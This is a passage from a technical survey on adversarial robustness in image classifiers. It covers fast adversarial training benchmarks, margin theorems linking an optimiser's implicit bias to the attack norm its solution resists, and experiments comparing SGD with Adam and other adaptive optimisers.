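In a third account, the collapse resembles a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network output a particular label. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can carry traces of that label, and a network could learn to classify from those traces instead of the image. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, prevented the collapse by discouraging similar perturbations within a class. But they also found that perturbations from different classes overlapped more after the collapse than before, which fits poorly with an explanation based on class-specific patterns.

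They also noticed that collapsed networks contain weights far from their layer's average, and penalizing these outliers kept training stable in all three runs at 16/255. In the same comparison, GradAlign collapsed in all three runs, although it had worked at that budget in 2020. The learning rates differed from those used in 2020, so whether a remedy works may depend on the training settings as well as the budget.

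*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that collapsed networks have lost nearly all the features they had used for several classes. These accounts are compatible with a breakdown of linearity, and they mostly describe other changes in the network that accompany it.

### Cost and accuracy compared with multi-step training

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares about twenty fast methods with PGD training, using the same networks, 100 passes over the data and no extra images for each. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for some of them, plus Pan's results under the same protocol. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

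| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 min |
| PGD, without averaging | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 116 min |
| Resets to the average, from Pan | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 min |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 min |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 min |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% | 26.20% | 18.74% | 30 min |
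| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 min |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 min |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 min |

LIET removes information about the label from training, NuAT penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed pictures, and FGSM-RS-CS keeps the loss from changing abruptly. Plain FGSM scores well above zero because the benchmark keeps the weights that did best against PGD on validation pictures, which amounts to early stopping.

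Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods match or surpass PGD training. These methods easily beat PGD without weight averaging, but they use averaged weights themselves, so the fair comparison is with PGD with averaging, in the first row. LIET is within half a point of that row on all three data sets and takes 33% to 40% of the time. The resets are at least as close and take about half the time on CIFAR-10. Pan also helped to develop LIET, so independent tests of both leading methods would be useful.

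The ranking of training methods depends on the attack used to test them. On CIFAR-10, LIET scored higher than PGD training with averaged weights under 50-step PGD (55.97% versus 54.17%) but lower under AutoAttack. *Fast adversarial training based on implicit sharpness aware regularization* (2026) reports 49.18% under 50-step PGD and training nearly three times as fast as PGD-based methods. The 49.18% figure isn't comparable with the AutoAttack results in the table.

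Reliability is still a weakness of one-step training. NuAT ranks second among the one-step methods on CIFAR-10 but last on Tiny-ImageNet. In one of Pan's runs, the model collapsed on test images while validation accuracy under PGD stayed high, so the usual check can miss a failure.

Larger budgets are harder still. At 16/255, GradAlign was more than 4 points behind ten-step PGD in 2020. The best one-step result Zhao and colleagues report at that budget is 22.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and 65% on clean pictures. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also notes that clean accuracy drops more as the budget grows.

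## Which perturbations each optimiser's solution resists in theory

The optimiser can affect a model's robustness even without adversarial training. A model with more weights than training examples can usually fit the training data perfectly in many ways, and an optimiser tends to reach one particular solution. Researchers call this tendency the optimiser's implicit bias.

For linear classifiers, where the theory is most complete, sign descent favours resistance to $\ell_1$ attacks rather than max-norm attacks, even though sign descent and FGSM are both built on the max norm. Coordinate descent, which is steepest descent under the $\ell_1$ norm, favours resistance to max-norm attacks.

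### From the score to the distance

For a linear classifier with two labels and score $s = y(w^\top x + b)$, the worst perturbation of size $\epsilon$ lowers the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_*$, the same amount that adversarial training subtracts. The smallest perturbation that brings $x$ to the decision boundary therefore has size

$$r = \frac{s}{\|w\|_*}.$$

This is the distance from $x$ to the boundary, measured in the attacker's norm. It equals $s/\|w\|_1$ for a max-norm attack, $s/\|w\|_2$ for a Euclidean attack and $s/\|w\|_\infty$ for an $\ell_1$ attack.

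The margin of a classifier is its smallest score over the training data, divided by a chosen norm of $w$. If that norm is the dual of the attacker's norm, the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. The classifier with the largest margin under $\|w\|_1$ therefore best resists max-norm attacks on its training data. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) takes this equivalence from a 2009 textbook on robust optimisation and combines it with a theorem about optimisers.

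### The margin theorem

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) showed that if some linear classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent on logistic regression converges in direction to the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin, even though the loss has no explicit margin term. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, extended the result to steepest descent under any norm, showing that the margin under that same norm converges to the largest possible value.

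The main idea of their proof is that the loss falls quickly compared with the growth of the weights. It takes only a few lines if the steps are very short. Let there be $n$ examples with scores $s_i = y_i \langle w, x_i \rangle$, and let the loss be $L(w) = \sum_i e^{-s_i}$. Let $\gamma$ be the largest possible margin under the norm $\|\cdot\|$, and let $w^\star$ be weights of norm 1 that reach it. Then

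$$\|\nabla L\|_* \ge \langle -\nabla L, w^\star \rangle = \sum_i e^{-s_i} \, y_i \langle w^\star, x_i \rangle \ge \gamma L.$$

Write $G$ for $\|\nabla L\|_*$. In the penalised form of steepest descent, the weights move at a speed proportional to $G$ and the loss falls at a rate proportional to $G^2$, with the same constant. Choose the unit of time so that the constant is 1. The quantity $\log(1/L)$ then grows at rate $G^2/L$, which is at least $\gamma G$, while $\|w\|$ grows at rate $G$ at most. Training that starts from $w = 0$, where $L = n$, therefore keeps $\log(1/L) \ge \gamma \|w\| - \log n$. The smallest score is at least $\log(1/L)$, because its term alone can't exceed the whole loss. Dividing by $\|w\|$ gives

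$$\frac{\min_i s_i}{\|w\|} \ge \gamma - \frac{\log n}{\|w\|}.$$

The loss goes to zero, which forces the weights to grow without limit, so the last term vanishes and the margin approaches $\gamma$.

Faghri and colleagues then apply the distance formula to show that an optimiser measuring its steps in one norm reaches the classifier that best resists perturbations measured in the dual norm.

| Method | Norm of the step | Margin it maximises | Attack it resists best |
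|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | $\ell_\infty$ | $\min_i s_i / \lVert w\rVert_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ |
| Gradient descent | $\ell_2$ | $\min_i s_i / \lVert w\rVert_2$ | $\ell_2$ |
| Coordinate descent | $\ell_1$ | $\min_i s_i / \lVert w\rVert_1$ | $\ell_\infty$ |

### An example with four features

Suppose the training data consist of one example, $x = (3, 1, 1, 1)$ with label $+1$, and the boundary must pass through the origin. (Adding a second example at $-x$ with label $-1$ would change nothing.) The loss gradient is always a negative multiple of $x$, so starting from zero, gradient descent moves along $(3, 1, 1, 1)$, sign descent along $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and coordinate descent along $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. These weights give $x$ scores of 12, 6 and 3. Dividing each score by the three dual norms of the corresponding weights gives the distances from $x$ to the boundary.

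| Method | $w$ | $\ell_1$ distance | $\ell_2$ distance | $\ell_\infty$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | $(1,1,1,1)$ | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Gradient descent | $(3,1,1,1)$ | 4 | 3.46 | 2 |
| Coordinate descent | $(1,0,0,0)$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each method has the largest distance in the column the theorem predicts. Under the max norm, sign descent is the worst of the three.

A max-norm attacker can change every feature at once. Against sign descent's classifier, lowering each feature by 1.5 gives $(1.5, -0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$, whose entries sum to zero. All four features contribute to the drop, including the three weak ones. Coordinate descent's classifier ignores the weak features, so the attacker must lower the first feature by 3.

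An $\ell_1$ attacker can divide a fixed total change among the features. Changing the first feature by 3 units is enough against coordinate descent's solution. Against sign descent's solution, the attacker needs a total change of 6, because the weight is spread evenly and each unit of change lowers the score by 1 whichever feature the attacker changes.

With a single example, the max-norm distance is the average size of the features for sign descent and the size of the largest feature for coordinate descent, so the two differ greatly only if a few features are much larger than the rest. For 100 random features from a standard normal distribution, typical distances are 0.8 for sign descent, 1.25 for gradient descent and 2.7 for coordinate descent.

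### Conditions of the theorem

The data must be linearly separable, and the step sizes must stay below a bound. The proof uses the exponential loss, but the result extends to the logistic loss and others with a similar tail. Coordinate descent on the exponential loss is a form of AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers. AdaBoost can converge to a different direction if it always takes the step length that lowers the loss most.

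With the exponential loss, the weights keep growing, so the starting point and the first steps eventually stop mattering. They can still matter with the squared loss, because the weights stop at a finite solution. Gunasekar and colleagues give a regression problem with two examples on which steepest descent under the $\ell_{4/3}$ norm reaches solutions that depend on the step size. Even with extremely small steps, it does not reach the solution closest to the starting point in that norm.

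Convergence can be very slow. With 1,000 examples, the bound above guarantees 90% of the largest margin only when $\gamma\|w\|$ reaches 69, and by then the loss is below $10^{-26}$. A real run may get close much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The intercept $b$ is a smaller complication because the theorem assumes a model without one. Faghri and colleagues suggest adding a constant feature or centring the data. Adding a constant feature makes $b$ one of the weights. The norm in the margin then includes $b$, even though an attacker can't change the constant feature, so the margin no longer exactly matches robustness.

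The distances also apply only to the training examples. A test image may lie much closer to the boundary, and the theorem does not guarantee that the classifier labels it correctly even before it is perturbed.

### Experiments on synthetic data

Faghri and colleagues tested the prediction on data with 100 features, drawn from a standard normal distribution and labelled by a random linear rule, using between about 3 and 100 examples. They trained for 10,000 steps, tuned each method's settings and repeated the runs with three seeds. To measure robustness, they attacked each classifier with increasing budgets and recorded the largest budget at which it still classified every training example correctly. For comparison, they computed the best possible classifier by convex optimisation.

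The results matched the theorem. Coordinate descent was the most robust under the max norm, gradient descent under the $\ell_2$ norm and sign descent under the $\ell_1$ norm. (One sentence in section 5.1 of the paper names coordinate descent for the $\ell_2$ norm, but the theorem gives gradient descent.) The differences grew as the ratio of features to examples rose, as expected, because fewer examples leave more classifiers to choose from. Coordinate descent ended slightly short of the best possible classifier, which Faghri and colleagues attribute to the limited number of steps.

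Adding a very small multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss had the same effect as coordinate descent. This is useful because coordinate descent changes one weight per step, so it would need at least $10^8$ steps to change every weight in a network with $10^8$ weights. Adversarial training also found the same classifier, but only when Faghri and colleagues set its perturbation budget to the largest that any linear classifier could withstand. If that budget is unknown, finding it requires training several models. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) extends the margin theorem to adversarial training of linear models.

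### Small batches

The theorem assumes exact gradients, which matters a good deal for sign descent. On a single example, the gradient is $-e^{-s_i} y_i x_i$. The factor $e^{-s_i}$ is large for examples with low scores, so training concentrates on the examples nearest the boundary. Taking the sign removes this factor, so with one example per batch and no momentum, signSGD adds $\eta \, y_i \, \mathrm{sign}(x_i)$ for each example, regardless of its score. If $\eta$ is constant, every pass over the data adds the same vector.

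That vector may not separate the data. If $(3, -1)$ and $(-1, 3)$ both have label $+1$, the weights $(1, 1)$ classify them correctly, but the two sign steps, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, cancel, much as in Karimireddy and colleagues' counterexample.

Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, study the problem for linear classifiers with several labels. Without momentum, they can guarantee correct classification in the worst case only with the full batch. They also construct data on which batches of one example lead to a fundamentally different solution from full-batch training. Momentum brings the margin close to the largest possible value because it averages the gradients before the optimiser takes their sign. The remaining gap shrinks as the batch grows or as the momentum parameter approaches 1. Variance reduction, which corrects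 each batch gradient using a full gradient computed once per pass, closes the gap for any batch size, but the guaranteed convergence is slower.

So the prediction of $\ell_1$ robustness applies better to Signum than to plain signSGD with small batches.

### How the architecture changes the resisted norm

Two models can represent exactly the same linear functions and still respond differently to the same optimiser. Suppose each weight in the four-feature example is a product, $w_i = u_i v_i$, and gradient descent trains the $u_i$ and $v_i$. The margin theorem for linear models no longer applies directly, but gradient descent still favours a small Euclidean norm, now in the new weights. For a given product,

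$$u_i^2 + v_i^2 \ge 2|u_i v_i| = 2|w_i|,$$

with equality when $u_i$ and $v_i$ have the same size. The smallest squared length that produces $w$ is therefore $2\|w\|_1$. A bias towards small Euclidean norm in $u$ and $v$ becomes a bias towards small $\ell_1$ norm in $w$, and gradient descent now favours robustness to max-norm attacks.

Starting from equal positive values, gradient descent shifts the weight towards the first feature, and the max-norm distance approaches 3, as with coordinate descent. How fast this happens depends on the size of the initial values. With very short steps, the distance is already 2.99 when the score reaches 10 if every $u_i$ and $v_i$ starts at 0.01, but only 1.70 if they start at 1. The second result is worse than the 2 that gradient descent achieves in the ordinary linear model. Sign descent still gives all four features equal weight, because it raises every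 $u_i$ and $v_i$ by the same amount.

Convolutional networks have a similar structure in the frequencies of the input. Faghri and colleagues consider a linear network with one convolutional layer, whose filter is as wide as the input, followed by one ordinary linear layer. The Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, turns convolution into multiplication, so each Fourier coefficient of the combined weights is the product of one coefficient from each layer. The inequality above then applies at each frequency, and gradient descent favours a small $\ell_1$ norm of the Fourier coefficients. Under further conditions on the steps and on convergence, the network is maximally robust to perturbations with limited amplitude at every frequency.

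That limit differs greatly from a limit on every pixel. If an input has $d$ entries, changing one of them by $a$ gives every frequency an amplitude of $a/\sqrt{d}$. A wave of height $a$ across the whole input has about the same max norm, but it gives each of just two frequencies an amplitude of $a\sqrt{d}/2$.

In the synthetic experiments, gradient descent on this network slowly approached the predicted solution. With more convolutional layers, the theory predicts an even stronger preference for solutions that use few frequencies, but it guarantees less about which solution gradient descent reaches. Practical convolutional networks use small filters and are not linear, so the result mainly shows that changing the architecture can change the norm in which the solution resists perturbations, even with the same optimiser.

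### Steepest descent in deep networks

A ReLU network without intercepts or skip connections is homogeneous, which means that multiplying all its weights by a positive number $a$ multiplies its output by $a^D$, where the degree $D$ is the number of layers. Its margin is the smallest score divided by $\|w\|^D$, so rescaling all the weights leaves the margin unchanged.

Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, prove a version of the margin theorem for homogeneous networks and steepest descent under any norm, in the limit of very short steps. Once the exponential loss, summed over the examples, is below 1, a smoothed version of the margin never decreases. If the direction of the weights settles, it settles at a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem of maximising the margin. (They name each margin after the dual norm, so their "$\ell_1$ margin" is the one that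 divides by the max norm of the weights.)

At a KKT point, the gradient of the norm balances a weighted sum of the gradients of the tightest constraints. The best solution normally satisfies this condition, but worse ones may too. In the model with products $u_i v_i$, any solution that puts positive weight only on the last three features is a KKT point if $u_i = v_i$ for every $i$. Its max-norm distance is 1, compared with 3 for the best solution. Gradient descent reaches such a solution only from special starting points, such as $u_1 = v_1 = 0$, but in a deep network it is hard to know which kind of KKT point training has reached.

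Tsilivis and colleagues measured margins and test accuracy, but not robustness, in two-layer ReLU networks trained on random inputs, with labels from a smaller network. Sign descent, gradient descent and coordinate descent each reached the largest value of its own margin, and smaller initial weights led to larger margins. But a larger margin didn't reliably bring higher test accuracy. When they trained with gradient descent until the network fitted the data and then switched to one of the other methods, accuracy hardly changed. Early training therefore seems to have mattered more for accuracy than the late phase that the theorem describes.

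### Adam's bias and the learning-rate schedule

The first analyses of Adam's implicit bias concluded that it maximises the Euclidean margin, like gradient descent, despite its close resemblance to sign descent. They attributed this to the small constant $c$ in Adam's denominator. As the loss approaches zero, the gradients shrink, and eventually $\sqrt{v}$ is negligible next to $c$. The update is then about $\eta m / c$, which is gradient descent with momentum.

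That stage comes very late. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues left out the constant and proved that on separable data, with a decreasing step size, Adam leads a linear classifier to the largest margin under the max norm of the weights. By the distance formula, its solution should therefore resist $\ell_1$ attacks best. Tsilivis and colleagues saw both stages when they trained two-layer networks to distinguish two MNIST digits. With $c = 10^{-8}$, Adam first raised the margin that sign descent raises, but that margin then fell somewhat as the Euclidean margin slowly rose. The second stage began only when the loss was below $10^{-7}$, long after accuracy had stopped changing, so the bias of sign descent better describes an ordinary run of Adam.

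*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, February 2026) extended the analysis to networks. Adam without the constant and Signum lead to KKT points for the max-norm margin. Muon leads to KKT points for a margin that divides by the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix. These results require that the direction of the weights converges with a positive margin and that the step size falls fast enough. The network must also be smooth, for example with squared-ReLU units. Ordinary ReLU networks need an additional assumption, which the paper's MNIST runs appeared to violate.

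The predicted ranking nevertheless held for both kinds of unit. They trained two-layer networks to classify 2,048 MNIST digits as odd or even, and each optimiser reached a larger value of its predicted margin than the others did, except that Signum beat Adam on the margin they share. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) uses the same margins to study how much training data an attacker can reconstruct from the weights.

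For a linear classifier with several labels, Muon's margin guarantees some robustness to Euclidean perturbations. Let row $w_j$ of the matrix $W$ hold the weights for label $j$. A perturbation $\delta$ can change the difference between the scores of labels $y$ and $j$ by at most $\|w_y - w_j\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$, and $\|w_y - w_j\|_2$ is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the spectral norm of $W$. A margin of $\gamma$ under the spectral norm therefore guarantees a Euclidean distance of at least $\gamma/\sqrt{2}$ to the decision boundary. Similarly, sign descent guarantees an $\ell_1$ distance of at least $\gamma/2$, where $\gamma$ is now the margin under the largest absolute entry of $W$. With more than two labels these are only lower bounds, so the classifier with the largest margin need not be the most robust.

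The assumption about the step size matters a great deal. In *Watch Your Step* (November 2026), Gronich and Vardi analysed Adam with step sizes proportional to $t^\alpha$, where $t$ is the training time. A constant step size has $\alpha = 0$, and a more negative $\alpha$ means faster decay. They found three regimes, whose limits depend on the degree $D$ of the network.

| Degree $D$ | Slow regime | Intermediate regime | Fast regime |
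|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\alpha < 0$ | 0 to 0.5 | $\alpha > 0.5$ |
| 2 | $\alpha < -0.5$ | −0.5 to 0 | $\alpha > 0$ |
| 3 | $\alpha < -0.67$ | −0.67 to −0.17 | $\alpha > -0.17$ |
| 10 | $\alpha < -0.9$ | −0.9 to −0.4 | $\alpha > -0.4$ |

In the slow regime, which the February paper covered, Adam has the max-norm bias. In the intermediate regime, it has the same bias if the gradient's direction converges to a vector with no zero entries. In the fast regime, which includes a constant step size for every network of degree 3 or more, the bias disappears. For deep linear networks, Gronich and Vardi prove that no norm of the weights describes the solutions Adam reaches across all data sets and starting points.

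This happens because of $v$, Adam's running average of past squared gradients. With the usual $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $\sqrt{v}$ takes about 1,400 steps to halve even if the gradients vanish. In the fast regime, the squared gradients shrink slightly faster than $v$ can decay. New gradients then add almost nothing to $v$, and the relative sizes of its entries settle at values that depend on the earlier part of the run. From then on, Adam behaves like gradient descent with a fixed scale for each weight. It tends towards a large margin under a weighted Euclidean norm, but the weighting differs from run to run. Gunasekar and colleagues had found a similar dependence on the starting point for AdaGrad, whose sums of squared gradients stop growing as the loss goes to zero.

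The memory also limits how fast the loss can fall. In the fast regime, with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the loss falls by a factor of ten about every 4,600 steps, whatever the step size.

Both papers analyse full-batch training without weight decay, long after the network has fitted the data. Large language models usually train with AdamW on small batches and stop much earlier. With weight decay, the weights needn't grow forever. In Lion's update, a weight stops growing when its size reaches $1/\lambda$, because the decay term $\lambda w$ then cancels the sign term. Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li that AdamW, if it converges, reaches a KKT point of the problem of minimising the loss under a limit on the max norm of the weights. Here the max norm limits the weights rather than entering through a margin.

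### Why a margin in the weights does not determine robustness

In a linear classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is $w$, so a norm of the weights measures how much the score can change per unit of input perturbation, measured in the dual norm. A network, by contrast, has far more weights than inputs, and its input gradient depends on products of weights and on which units are active.

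If a network's score $f$ is linear in the input out to the boundary, the distance from $x$ to the boundary is

$$r = \frac{y f(x)}{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_*}.$$

Faghri and colleagues derive this as the natural extension of the linear case. It contains the norm of the input gradient but no norm of the weights. It also fails if the gradient changes a lot within that distance, as it does after catastrophic overfitting.

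The weights do limit how steep the network can be. Take a two-layer ReLU network with $h$ hidden units, no intercepts and no weight larger than $M$. The output of a ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so a perturbation $\delta$ changes the output of the network by at most $hM^2\|\delta\|_1$. The max-norm margin of this network is the smallest score divided by $M^2$, and each training example is therefore at an $\ell_1$ distance of at least

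$$\frac{\text{margin}}{h}$$

from the boundary. Something of the linear result survives, since a bias towards a large max-norm margin raises a guarantee against $\ell_1$ attacks. But the guarantee is weak for a wide network, and the true distance may be much larger. Two networks can also compute the same function and have different margins. Rescaling a hidden unit's weights without changing any output, for example, can increase $M$ tenfold and so divide the margin by 100.

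A network can have a large margin and still have poor robustness. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks trained on $n$ examples with $d$ features. The examples all have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly perpendicular to one another. One robust network for such data has a hidden unit for each example, active near that example and inactive near the others, so the input gradient at each example comes from a single unit. An attacker needs a Euclidean perturbation proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ to change its prediction, so the network is about as robust as any classifier could be on this data.

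Gradient descent with very short steps doesn't find that network. Vardi and colleagues prove that if there are not too many examples and neither label is too rare, then at every KKT point of the Euclidean margin problem, a perturbation of length proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$ changes the label the network gives a training example. This holds however wide the network is. The same perturbation, up to its sign, works for every training example. It points along $\sum_i y_i x_i$, so it depends only on the training data and would also work against another network trained on the same examples.

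The length $\sqrt{d/n}$ also appears in the linear case. If the examples are exactly perpendicular, the linear classifier with the largest Euclidean margin has weights $\sum_i y_i x_i / d$. Its score has magnitude 1 on every example and its weights have length $\sqrt{n/d}$, so each example is exactly $\sqrt{d/n}$ from the boundary. With 10,000 features and 1,000 examples, that distance is 3.2, while the robust network withstands perturbations of length up to about 25. By this measure, the trained network is little more robust than the linear classifier.

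The norm of the weights sums over all the hidden units, so using a separate unit for each example makes it large. Robustness near an example, however, depends only on the units active there. A network that shares units among many examples can have smaller weights and a larger margin, but an attacker can exploit the contributions of all those examples at once.

The proof covers only data sets with fewer examples than features, or ones in which few examples lie exactly at the margin. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation changed nearly all the predicted labels in much larger data sets. Their theorem concerns gradient descent and Euclidean attacks. Gronich and Vardi list how Adam's and Muon's biases affect adversarial robustness as an open question.

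## Robustness after ordinary training with SGD and with adaptive optimisers

Networks trained with SGD often resist small perturbations somewhat better than networks trained with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, RMSprop and AdaGrad, which scale each gradient entry according to its past size. This agrees with the margin theorem's ranking of gradient descent and sign descent under Euclidean and max-norm attacks. But the gap is small compared with the effect of adversarial training, and it depends on each optimiser's tuning.

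### A regression problem with private features

In *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Khoury (2020) analysed a problem that Wilson and colleagues built in 2017 to show that adaptive optimisers can generalise badly. Each example has a label of $+1$ or $-1$, and more than half are positive. The first feature equals the label, and the second and third are always 1. Each example also has five private features, which are zero in every other example. A positive example has a 1 in one of its private features, and a negative example has a 1 in all five. The model is linear and the loss is squared error.

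Starting from zero, a sign step raises the first three weights and the weights on the private features of positive examples by the same amount, and lowers the weights on the private features of negative examples by that amount. The training scores are then plus or minus four times that amount, so the errors remain equal in size and every later step points the same way. The fit is exact when each weight has size 1/4. Wilson and colleagues showed that the usual adaptive methods also reach this solution. SGD instead finds the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean length, which puts nearly all its weight on the first feature.

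A new example has zeros in all the private features of the training examples, but an attacker can change every one of them. With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative training examples, the max-norm distance from a positive test example to the adaptive solution's boundary is

$$\frac{3}{3 + n_+ + 5n_-},$$

which shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. For SGD, the distance tends to 1/4. The table gives the distances for 60 positive and 40 negative training examples.

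| Solution | $\ell_1$ distance | $\ell_2$ distance | $\ell_\infty$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 3.00 | 0.18 | 0.011 |
| SGD | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.26 |
| First feature only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(For the adaptive solution's $\ell_2$ distance, Khoury's formula gives 0.20, because the proof doesn't use the shortest possible perturbation. Both values shrink at the same rate.)

By the distance formula, a small max norm of the weights protects against $\ell_1$ attacks rather than max-norm attacks. The adaptive solution has a small max norm, which is why Khoury found the max-norm result surprising, and it is the best of the three in the $\ell_1$ column.

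The adaptive solution also fails without an attacker. It gives a new positive example a score of 3/4 and a new negative one a score of 1/4, so it labels both positive. Real networks trained with Adam have similar clean accuracy to those trained with SGD, so this failure can't explain a difference in robustness between them.

### Khoury's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Khoury also trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For each optimiser, Khoury searched over learning rates (and momentum, where it applied) and chose the setting that gave the most robust network on 5,000 held-out images. The score below is the accuracy under attack, averaged over all budgets from zero to a fixed maximum.

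| Optimiser | MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | MNIST, $\ell_2$ | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Adam | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| RMSprop | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| AdaGrad | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

A version of SGD does best in two columns and an adaptive optimiser in the other two. RMSprop has the clearest lead, on MNIST under max-norm attacks. At a budget of 0.2, it kept 22% accuracy, while Adam, the next best, kept 7%.

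Khoury nevertheless concluded that non-adaptive methods consistently produce more robust models. SGD, with or without momentum, came first or tied for first in six of eight experiments, but four of those six used adversarial training. Each score in the table also comes from a single trained network, so differences of one or two hundredths may be due to chance.

### Seven data sets and three kinds of perturbation

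Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, found a much more consistent gap in robustness. They trained networks with SGD, Adam and RMSprop on seven image data sets, three times each, and picked the learning rate with the best clean validation accuracy. They used no weight decay or batch normalisation (which rescales a network's internal values), and no momentum in SGD or RMSprop.

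They then tested each network on images with Gaussian noise, and under $\ell_2$ and max-norm attacks from Croce and Hein's suite. Robust accuracy in the table is the average over these three perturbations, each at a single strength. Each cell lists the values for SGD, Adam and RMSprop, in that order. The last column gives an upper bound on how fast the network's output can change with its input.

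| Data set | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7 / 99.1 / 98.9 | 78.0 / 65.6 / 63.5 | 3.8 / 5.8 / 6.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.2 / 91.0 / 91.2 | 78.0 / 67.6 / 71.3 | 3.8 / 8.1 / 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2 / 90.7 / 90.5 | 63.2 / 57.7 / 56.5 | 26.8 / 28.7 / 37.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7 / 85.4 / 85.2 | 55.7 / 45.3 / 47.6 | 40.4 / 41.9 / 41.7 |
| SVHN | 96.1 / 96.5 / 96.4 | 69.1 / 65.6 / 65.4 | 22.7 / 30.5 / 28.3 |
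| Caltech101 | 86.0 / 88.1 / 88.4 | 71.4 / 55.0 / 53.2 | 18.5 / 26.2 / 45.8 |
| Imagenette | 89.4 / 89.8 / 89.8 | 67.6 / 58.9 / 58.0 | 24.0 / 28.6 / 27.1 |

On CIFAR-100 and Caltech101, which have about a hundred classes each, an answer counts as correct if the true label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Clean accuracies differ by at most 2.4 points within a row, and Adam's is usually slightly higher than SGD's. Under perturbation, SGD's accuracy is 3.5 to 16.4 points higher than Adam's.

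The averages combine quite different effects. On MNIST, SGD led Adam by 19 points under the max-norm attack and only 6 under noise. On CIFAR-10, it led by 10 points under noise and 3.4 under each attack, so most of the averaged gap there comes from noise rather than attacks.

The budgets were also small. The CIFAR-10 average uses a max-norm budget of 1/255, at which networks trained with SGD kept 53.9% accuracy and those trained with Adam kept 50.6%. Accuracy fell to 21.3% and 13.9% at 2/255, and to below 1% for both at 4/255. Networks trained on PGD attacks keep about half their accuracy at 8/255. Training with SGD therefore helps an undefended network withstand slightly larger perturbations, but it does not amount to a defence.

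Within those limits, SGD was the most robust optimiser in the main experiments, except at some of the weakest perturbations, where the optimisers were nearly level. Adding momentum to SGD changed little. With batch normalisation, SGD's lead over Adam on CIFAR-10 at 1/255 grew to 11 points. SGD also led on a set of spoken commands, but all three optimisers started with a learning rate of 0.1 on that task, at least 200 times the rate that Ma and colleagues chose for Adam on images.

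### How the sign puts weight on empty frequencies

Ma and colleagues trace the gap to parts of the input that carry no useful signal. The discrete cosine transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves of different frequencies. In natural pictures, most of the energy is in the low frequencies. When they removed more than half of the waves from the training pictures, either the weakest or those with the highest frequencies, accuracy on unaltered test pictures hardly changed.

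They then divided the frequencies into ten bands and added noise to one band at a time. Noise in the lowest band hurt all the networks about equally. Noise in higher bands did little to the networks trained with SGD, but on several data sets it did much more damage to those trained with Adam and RMSprop.

A linear model with squared loss shows how this could happen. Its weight gradient is a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it. If no training input contains a certain wave, neither does the gradient, so gradient descent leaves the weight on that wave at its initial value. But sign descent takes the sign of the gradient pixel by pixel, and the result can contain waves that the gradient lacks.

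Ma and colleagues work this out for inputs with three pixels, which are sums of three waves:

$$\frac{(1,1,1)}{\sqrt{3}}, \qquad \frac{(1,0,-1)}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \frac{(1,-2,1)}{\sqrt{6}}.$$

The training inputs contain only the first two, with variances of 0.01 and 0.0025. The correct weights on those two waves are 5 and 10. The weight on the third doesn't affect the training loss. In their experiment, the weights on the waves start at $(0.01, -0.01, 0.02)$, and $\eta = 0.01$. With exact gradients, sign descent goes through the following stages:

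1. The pixel gradient starts at about $(-0.047, -0.029, -0.011)$. All three entries are negative, so the sign step raises every pixel weight equally. That is a pure step along the first wave.
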